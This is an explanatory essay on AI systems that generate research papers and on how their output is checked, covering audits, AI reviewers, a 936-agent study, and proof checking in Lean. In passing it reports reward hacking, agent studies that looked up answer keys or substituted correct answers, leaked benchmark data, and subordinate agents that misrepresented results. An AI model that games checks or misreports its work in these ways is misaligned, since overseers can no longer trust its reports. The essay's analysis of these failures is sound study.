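ScientistTwo's output also goes through four audits that Google developed for an earlier system, ScientistOne. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents the audits as a way to check the integrity of AI-generated papers in general.

- *Score verification* runs the code again and compares the output with the numbers in the paper.
- *Specification compliance* checks that the code follows the rules of the task. This is meant to catch reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of solving the problem.
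- *Reference verification* looks for citations to papers that don't exist.
- *Method-code alignment* checks that the paper accurately describes what the code does.

ScientistTwo tries to fix such problems before the final audit. It discards solutions that break the rules, corrects false references using web search, and rewrites the method section where it doesn't match the code. Nam and colleagues tested the system on the ICML problems without these repairs. All 50 papers passed score verification, but one had code that broke the rules, 11 described their method inaccurately, and 19 of 1,840 references failed the check. With the repairs, the 49 remaining papers passed all four audits.

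The audits compare the paper with its code, its task and its references. Score verification reruns the code, so it repeats any mistakes the code contains. *ScientistOne* (2026) lists two harder checks as unsolved: whether a cited paper supports the claim attached to it, and whether a paper's conclusions are justified.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who chooses the question | Where the data come from | What ends the search | Who or what checks the result | Reported cost or time |
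|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist with a template | A person sets the area; a model picks the idea | The template | At most five experiments | An automated reviewer | Under $15 per paper |
| The AI Scientist with tree search | A person gives a broad topic; a model picks the idea | Public datasets and any that people add | The computing budget | An automated reviewer; people also selected the workshop papers | Several hours to over 15 hours per paper |
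| Finance papers | People choose the topic; a model writes a hypothesis for each result | Company accounts and stock returns | Every signal has gone through the tests | Statistical tests check the signal, but the pipeline has no reviewer for the text | About 12 hours for nearly 400 papers |
| Project APE | An agent proposes policy questions; other models rank them | Public databases | The agent finishes its revisions | Models from several companies | – |
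| ScientistTwo | People pick a problem from a recent paper | That paper's benchmark | Four successful ideas or four rounds | Critic agents, simulated reviewers and the four audits | $3,765 and two to three days per paper |

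## How good are the studies that machines produce?

ScientistTwo's audits do not establish whether a study was worth doing or whether its conclusions are justified. Developers and their critics have asked conference reviewers, AI reviewers, and researchers who have worked on the question themselves to judge this. Judges who know more about the question have tended to give lower marks, although the tests also differ in the models they used and in how much of the work people had already done.

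### A workshop accepts one paper out of three

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside a conference and are easier to get into. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones.

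One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not reach that threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw all three, whatever the outcome.

At a 70% acceptance rate, three typical submissions would produce about two acceptances, so one out of three is slightly below average. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about deep-learning ideas that hadn't worked. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

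Even at main conferences, acceptance depends partly on luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and report only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by submitting to only one venue, but they had picked the three papers from a larger set of outputs.

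The company Intology reports that its AI system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. A single acceptance doesn't show how often a system can produce a paper of that standard.

### What a rating from an AI reviewer can show

Human reviewers for dozens of machine-written papers are hard to find, so most developers use language models. Lu and colleagues tested their own AI reviewer by comparing its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%. This is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. The human committees at NeurIPS agreed with each other equally well by this measure.

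However, the AI reviewer tended to err by accepting papers, and human reviewers by rejecting them. The AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 32. An AI reviewer with these error rates would accept about 62, and only 27 of those would be among the conference's 32. Acceptance by this AI reviewer is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by people.

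ScientistTwo has the best results from AI reviewers so far. Nam and colleagues report that it beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. The median improvement was 7.7%, and a few large gains raised the average to 25.2%. Two AI reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, then rated the 86 papers out of 10. ScholarPeer is also the simulated reviewer inside ScientistTwo, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer was not used to develop the system. The table compares the ratings with those of the human-written papers the problems came from.

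| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer: rating, share accepted | Stanford reviewer: rating, share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at ICLR 2026 | 5 | 6.8, 60% | 5.2, 60% |
| ScientistTwo, on ICLR problems | 4 | 7.0, 100% | 5.4, 75% |
| Accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 38 | 6.2, 66% | 5.5, 76% |
| ScientistTwo, on NeurIPS problems | 33 | 7.3, 88% | 5.6, 76% |
| Spotlight papers at ICML 2026 | 64 | 6.9, 80% | 6.1, 97% |
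| ScientistTwo, on ICML problems | 49 | 7.6, 94% | 5.7, 69% |

ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's papers above even the ICML spotlights, the papers the conference singled out. The Stanford reviewer rated them well below the spotlights and only 0.1 to 0.2 points above ordinary accepted papers. The ICLR comparison involves nine papers in total, so it shows very little.

ScientistTwo revises its papers to answer ScholarPeer's criticisms, which explains much of the difference. Before revision, the papers on ICML problems averaged 5.2 from ScholarPeer and 5.6 from the Stanford reviewer. After two rounds, ScholarPeer's average rose to 7.6 and the Stanford reviewer's to 5.7. The revisions had some wider benefit, since the Stanford reviewer accepted 69% of the papers afterward, up from 49%. Its average rose only slightly, so many papers had probably been just below its threshold for acceptance.

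A system can also beat a published score by changing only the configuration. Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, which edits existing code to raise a single score. They examined AutoSOTA's changes to the code of five ICLR papers and found only configuration changes, each at most a few lines long. On the four ICLR problems where they compared the two systems, AutoSOTA's median gain was 5.0% and ScientistTwo's was 2.2%. ScientistTwo did better on the 33 NeurIPS problems, with a median gain of 7.0% against 3.7%.

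Nine human reviewers also scored 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and judged them about as good as accepted human papers, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Their judgment is stronger evidence than either AI rating. But most of the evidence comes from the system's developers, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no public release that outsiders could test.

The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct. But a reviewer can write useful criticisms and still give unreliable scores. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators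 agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

Novelty is especially difficult to judge from a description. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, discuss a benchmark on which the rated novelty of a method had almost no correlation with how well it worked (-0.06). They point out that the novelty ratings could still be right, because an original method can fail. But a high novelty rating doesn't indicate that the method works.

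AI ratings are more useful for detecting large differences between systems. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, reports that the Stanford reviewer gave the system's 165 papers an average score of 5.00, while 110 papers from six earlier systems averaged 2.74. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points, like those between ScientistTwo's papers and the accepted papers, are too small to support a ranking.

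### A society of 936 agents

For 12 weeks in 2026, 936 AI agents shared a chat workspace and a preprint server, where they could post papers without waiting for peer review. They wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv, reports the results. Maier (2026) describes them in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

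Thirty-five human laboratories ran the agents, and about two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Most experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents published their code and data, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

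Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts on a 10-point scale, with author details removed. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour, 1.27 higher for reproducibility and 2.08 higher for claim calibration (how well the strength of a claim fits the evidence). The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

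The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replications. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The first laboratory's procedures therefore seem to explain the advantage better than any general strength of the agents. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) nevertheless summarises the result as agents producing more rigorous research than humans.

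The high scores for claim calibration should also be read with caution. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. This is a basic mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Human authors make it too, so the agents' papers could still be better calibrated than the human ones. But the project also tested 21 AI judge configurations that read only a paper's text, and all of them failed a simple check that used text with scrambled words. The two Gemini judges also read only text.

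The agents learned to report failures. Other agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit, and only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 posted corrections to claims they had made before their papers came out.

### Diagnosing a problem without solving it

The agents' largest line of research was continual learning, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' continual learning studies with 166 papers on the same subject from major conferences in 2025 and 2026.

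| Share of papers that | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method they tested | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves, and proposed no solution. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

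This comparison favours the humans, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies for it. Selection could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. If a conference accepts 32% of submissions and 90% of the accepted papers contain something new, then about 29% of all submissions do even if none of the rejected papers do, which is still more than the agents' 20%. The rewards may also have contributed to the gap, since agents that get full credit for a negative result have less reason to keep looking for a fix.

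The agents also built little on one another's ideas when they worked together. Their citation chains were no deeper than expected by chance. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring alternatives.

### Reading the paper or running the code

One laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research* in the final week. Its AI referees produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but the two rates were so close that the objection was almost no help in telling whether a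 draft was still faulty.

Reading the code was much more informative. When the referees ran out of credit and stopped, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One study's program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key. Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third study's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

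After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into scripts that could run on the studies' data. The criticisms that referees had called major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees therefore judged which criticisms mattered better than chance, but about half of the major ones did not change the main conclusion, and the scripts had to be run to identify them.

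An agent can run code and still misinterpret the output. Some agents sent too many requests to a model, plotted the thousands of error messages that resulted, and described the plot as showing a "collapse" of self-improvement. In audits, other agents reproduced every headline number they tested, but the journal still flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions.

### Experts check a report one statement at a time

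An earlier test in other sciences found a similar gap between calculation and interpretation. Kosmos, an agent from the company Edison Scientific, spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the literature before it writes a report. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues write in *Kosmos* (2025) that independent scientists checked 102 statements from such reports and judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but 57.9% for statements that combined findings into an interpretation.

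The last figure is 11 of 19 statements, so it is imprecise, and the models are now more than a year old. An accurate statement can also be unoriginal. Still, Kosmos provides rare evidence from outside machine learning, where nearly all the other tests were done. Results from machine learning may not carry over to fields with slower experiments, or to mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof and AI systems have solved famous open problems.

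### The original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues wanted an agent's research to be judged by people who had already spent months on the same question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the research question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training.

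They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about models that work with tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model was prepared for. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for graphics chips. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and could search the web, delegate work to other agents and consult several AI reviewers.

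The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the data-shift paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). The highest individual mark was 3 out of 4, for the persona paper's originality.

The agents did the technical work well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every fault in their computing environment. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting. For example, training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but the persona agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not.

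The agents' choices were much weaker. The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to test three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. The data-shift agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It had more than 100 hours left but tried no other approach, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

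Both agents made poor use of good advice. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

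Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better conclusion. Subordinate agents did so in five cases, and the main agent caught the problem each time. But an agent can report its results honestly and still choose its tests badly. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, thought that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

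The experiment also helps in interpreting the AI ratings of ScientistTwo's papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which accepted 72% of those papers, was the most lenient tool in the shadow evaluation. It recommended accepting early drafts of the agents' papers, and both agents cited these recommendations in their final reports. The stricter AI reviewers were closer to the human verdict, but they were tested only on papers that deserved rejection, so they may reject every paper regardless of quality.

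ScientistTwo also used Claude Opus 4.8, along with Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the age of the models can't explain why it did so much better. Its scaffold, judges and task were all different. ScientistTwo received a method to improve, a dataset and a score to beat. The agents in the shadow evaluation had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they failed to do so.

The result may not generalise far. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders might also have favoured their own approach. Evans found that scientists prefer ideas that resemble their own, although this should have helped the agents, whose hypotheses resembled the authors'. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting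 that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, thinks that a scaffold with tighter constraints would easily have fixed some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Nature news story. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating the data-shift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, which they set up to send the agent back to work if it stopped early. This agent found a real dataset with shifted data, an improvement on the artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and again produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution. Codex is a general-purpose scaffold, so the test doesn't show whether one built specifically for research would fix some of the problems.

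### Newer models on an employer's tasks

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has since tested newer models on its own work. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include planning research projects and designing graphics, and Epoch applies the standard it expects of its staff. The top-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

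Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. A model can have a high average and still fall short of that standard, because a report that satisfies most of the criteria may be unusable if it misses the main finding.

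On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The first two faults resemble those of the agents in the shadow evaluation, so they persist in newer models. One organisation set the tasks, and its staff graded the results. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a particular problem for any system that lets a model decide when its paper is finished.

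## Does skill at finding errors carry over to producing studies?

AI systems have become good at finding errors much faster than they have become good at research. On one set of economics papers, the best models went from finding about 30% of the planted errors to finding 99%. But when agents had to answer an open research question in the shadow evaluation, the original authors gave them a reject and a strong reject. One argument for expecting this gap to close runs as follows:

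1. Checking a study is easier than producing one.
2. A system can use a checker to improve its output. It can generate many candidate studies and keep those that pass, or developers can train it on the checker's verdicts.
3. Better checkers will therefore lead to better studies.

The argument has held up well in mathematics. Whether it works elsewhere depends mostly on how many unsound studies the checker lets through.

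### Is checking easier than producing?

Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But to check a proposed group, a program only has to look up whether each of its 44,850 pairs of people are friends.

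Reasoning can also be easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model has to find a chain of deductions that leads to the conclusion to produce an argument, but only has to judge whether each step follows to check one.

Facts are different because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check a proposed date without looking it up. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test in which a model was no better at verifying answers to factual questions than at generating them, and other work in which models were better at generating than at verifying.

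Some empirical claims are much easier to check than others. Finding the missing zero in the black plastic study took one multiplication, but measuring how much of the chemical gets into food in an ordinary kitchen could take as much work as the original study. Checking is easy when the paper, data and code already contain the evidence of a mistake.

Filtering is also harder than finding errors, because a filter has to establish that no serious mistake remains, while an error finder is useful if it finds one real mistake.

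A model that learns to check answers doesn't automatically learn to produce them, even when checking is easy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that a small model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start) without learning to generate them. The paper also proves that a model can become a reliable verifier while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that factor is two, a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance ends with at most two in a billion. Developers therefore have to use the checker to filter the producer's answers or to supply rewards during training.

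### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that a share *p* of the candidate studies is sound. The filter passes a share *s* of the sound ones and a share *q* of the unsound ones, so *q* is its false-positive rate. Then:

sound share of what passes = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Take 100,000 candidates of which 1% are sound, and a filter that passes 60% of the sound ones. The result depends heavily on *q*:

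| Share of unsound studies that pass (*q*) | Sound studies that pass | Unsound studies that pass | Sound share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 9,900 | 6% |
| 1% | 600 | 990 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 99 | 86% |

A very good checker today would achieve a *q* of about 10%. Google's Paper Assistant Tool missed about 10% of the errors in its test on withdrawn papers, so it might pass about one in ten papers that contain a single such error. If it were used to filter these candidates, 94% of the papers it passed would be unsound.

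Rejecting fewer sound studies hardly helps. If the filter passed all of them and *q* stayed at 10%, the share of sound studies in the collection would rise only from 6% to 9%. A better producer helps much more. If 30% of the candidates were sound, 72% of those that passed the original filter would be sound.

An AI verifier let flawed proofs through in a project on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's AI system, Aletheia, on 700 conjectures that a database listed as open. The verifier read the attempted proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and human experts then evaluated the ones that passed. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia reported solutions to 212 problems, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them.

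The experts counted 13 problems as addressed, so 6.5% of the gradable answers settled the problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists five of the 13 as seemingly new solutions and eight as already solved in the literature. If each conjecture counts as one candidate, the AI filter passed at least 27% of the failures, which people then had to remove.

### Why more attempts don't repair a leaky filter

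The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula, so ten times as many candidates give ten times as many sound studies and ten times as many unsound ones.

When a system works on one problem and stops at the first answer that passes, it is easy to miss how likely that answer is to be unsound. With the 10% filter from the table, each attempt has about a 10.5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one answer has passed is 67% after ten attempts, and after 50 it is almost certain. But the answer that passes still has only a 6% chance of being sound.

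In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. They had models generate many solutions per task, sometimes 200 or more, accepted those that passed basic tests, and then checked the accepted solutions with much more thorough tests. Weaker models were more likely to produce programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

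When they also counted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A model usually solves an easy task in its first few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty was large enough, the best number for a weak model was zero. The models are now old, but the formula still applies to newer ones, which would start with a higher *p*.

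A second checker can lower *q* if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checkers with the same rates would together pass 1% of the unsound studies and 36% of the sound ones, which raises the share of passed studies that are sound from 6% to 27%. If the second checker misses every error the first one misses, the share stays at 6%. Current models often succeed and fail on the same studies, so a second model probably helps less than an independent checker would.

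### Training on the checker's verdicts

Developers can use the checker to train a model instead of to discard bad candidates. They reward the model for candidates that pass, so that it produces more like them. This can change *q*, because the model learns which mistakes the checker notices.

Suppose a checker catches every unsound study except those whose only flaw is a biased sample, and that these make up 10% of unsound studies. Before training, *q*, the share of unsound studies that pass, is 10%. Training then rewards sound studies and biased ones equally, and the model gradually stops making the mistakes the checker catches. If training does nothing else, almost everything the model produces will eventually pass, but only 6% will be sound. Almost all the remaining unsound studies will have the flaw the checker misses, so *q* will be close to 100%. An error rate measured on ordinary papers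 will therefore no longer describe how the checker performs on this model's papers.

People can do the same thing without AI. A significance test at the usual 5% level passes 5% of studies in which there is no effect. A researcher who tries ten independent analyses and reports the best one raises that rate to 40%.

ScientistTwo shows a milder version of this problem. When the system revised its papers to answer one AI reviewer's criticisms, that reviewer's scores rose sharply, but scores from a second reviewer that the system had not used barely changed. The system was revising papers rather than being trained, but most of the gain still depended on which reviewer was judging. Developers can at least detect the problem by holding back a second reviewer, as they did here.

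Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on imperfect checkers may learn to exploit them. But training can also teach more general skills. Faraday, which was trained on an AI judge's scores, did better than larger models on replication tasks it had not been trained on. The judge could rerun the code, which made it harder to earn a high score with a well-written paper alone.

### Mathematics has a filter that barely leaks

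A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Mathematicians write such proofs in languages like Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows as stated, unless Lean itself has a bug, which is very unlikely. This brings *q* close to zero, so nearly everything that passes is sound, however small *p* is.

More attempts now help. If one attempt in 1,000 is sound and the filter passes 60% of the sound ones, 5,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance that it accepts at least one sound proof. Rejecting some good proofs does little harm, because the system can keep trying.

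Until recently, translating an ordinary proof into Lean took experts a long time, and AI translations were unreliable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series of updates on mathematics and AI, reports that a May 2026 Meta paper that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the formalisation worked. By November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

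On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers offering solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. They count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

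Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves focus very strongly only for brief periods, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak. A 2019 proof covered the two-dimensional case. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The key step was constructing a new differential equation.

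In November, Anthropic released a Lean-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows like a fixed power of the grid's size *n*. The proof shows that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

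Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP* that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3.

These results show that generating and checking can produce important new mathematics, but not that a good checker is enough. Lean was already available in January 2025, with an error rate close to zero, but Fortnow and Gasarch (2025), in *Our Days Are Numbered*, were still looking forward to AI that could translate well-written proofs into it. The improvement over the next two years came from models getting better at finding proofs and writing them in Lean. Even then, OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given in the October release, so for most of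 them the checker never received a correct proof.

### What a proof checker doesn't judge

Lean checks the proof of a theorem as written, which may not be the theorem its writer meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. Sometimes even the intended theorem is unclear. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), AI systems solved the problem with a Lean proof, but the wording on the problem website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant.

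People can often settle this without reading the proof. The paper for one of OpenAI's October results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines and uses a standard definition. A mathematician can read those nine lines and use Lean to check the proof.

A paper's prose needs checking separately from its Lean proof, because the argument in the prose can be wrong even when the Lean proof is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that readers could then misunderstand why the theorem holds. OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

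Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of VP ≠ VNP. Valiant and the mathematicians who worked on his conjecture for decades had already established that VP ≠ VNP mattered. People also choose which problems go into benchmarks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. According to Epoch AI, its creators chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that it measures the ability to solve problems rather than find them, and that finding the right question is harder in much of mathematics.

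### An empirical study has no equivalent of Lean

A program can verify that a study's code produces the published numbers, but not that the study measured the right thing. In the black plastic study, the chemical measurements of the utensils' handles could be accurate and still be weak evidence of what ends up in food.

Interpreting a null result also takes judgement. One version of the extended mail-voting study found a non-significant Democratic gain of 0.4 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect and also with an effect large enough to decide a close election. Someone has to judge how large an effect would matter and whether the study could have detected it. The agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* often skipped this step.

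These gaps put a lower limit on *q*. If 10% of unsound studies are unsound only because they used an invalid measure or asked a question that their data can't answer, a checker that catches every error in arithmetic, citations and code still passes all of them. If 1% of candidates are sound, the result is again the one in the first row of the table.

New measurements can close some of the gaps, but slowly. Google's AlphaEvolve generates many candidate programs, keeps those with the highest scores and develops them further. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that in materials science, AlphaEvolve's top scorers are only leads, because someone still has to make a promising catalyst and test it. Laboratory tests then determine which candidates to keep, but they cost too much to allow thousands of attempts per problem.

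### Can a model learn which questions are worth asking?

Defenders of the argument can reply that research judgement is itself a skill. Scientists learn it partly from seeing which papers other people build on, what reviewers say and which findings hold up. A model could train on the same kinds of feedback, using citations, expert ratings and replication results. If it learned to predict them well, it could judge questions and measures that no program can check today.

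Two cases in *Conjecture Machines* suggest that AI systems already have some judgement about which ideas to pursue. The microbiologist José Penadés gave Google's Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses, a problem about antibiotic resistance that his team had already solved but not published. It returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the one the team had spent most of a decade working out. In the second case, Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did.

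The drug result is less impressive than it looks, because if two of five drugs work, a random split into groups of three and two has a 30% chance of putting both in the group of three. Google also built the system and chose which cases to describe. In both cases a scientist had posed the question, so the agent showed judgement only about possible answers.

There is some evidence that models can learn from replications. In the Center for Open Science's forecasting competition, accuracy improved once teams could train on the first round's outcomes. But many forecasts were overconfident about claims from a different project, which suggests that part of what the models had learned was specific to the earlier studies. A replication shows whether a claim holds up, but it doesn't show whether the claim was worth testing. Models also have few replications to learn from, and even the SCORE programme's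 covered only 164 papers.

Expert ratings are quicker to collect, but experts disagree, as they did when ranking replication attempts for Faraday's developers. A model can still learn from noisy ratings if it has enough of them, because random disagreements average out. But more ratings won't remove preferences that experts share, such as the one Evans found among scientists for ideas that resemble their own.

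Citations are by far the most plentiful training signal, but they take years to accumulate. They also measure attention, which a false but alarming result can attract as easily as a true one. Because only published work gets cited, a model trained on citations can't learn how the ideas that scientists abandoned would have turned out.

Current agents show little sign that this judgement comes with general ability. The agents in the shadow evaluation did the technical work well but chose their tests badly, and the newer models that Epoch AI tried in November 2026 had some of the same weaknesses. Neither evaluation involved a model trained specifically to judge research, so such training might still help.

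A learned judge would also be a filter, and a producer trained to satisfy it could learn which flaws it misses. Lean's *q* is close to zero by design, but measuring *q* for a judge of research questions requires finding out which questions were good. One way would be to train a judge only on work published before a certain date, have it and a panel of experts each choose from the same new proposals, and carry out both selections without telling the evaluators who chose which. Researchers would also have to carry out some of the proposals that both rejected, to find out whether any good ones were turned down.

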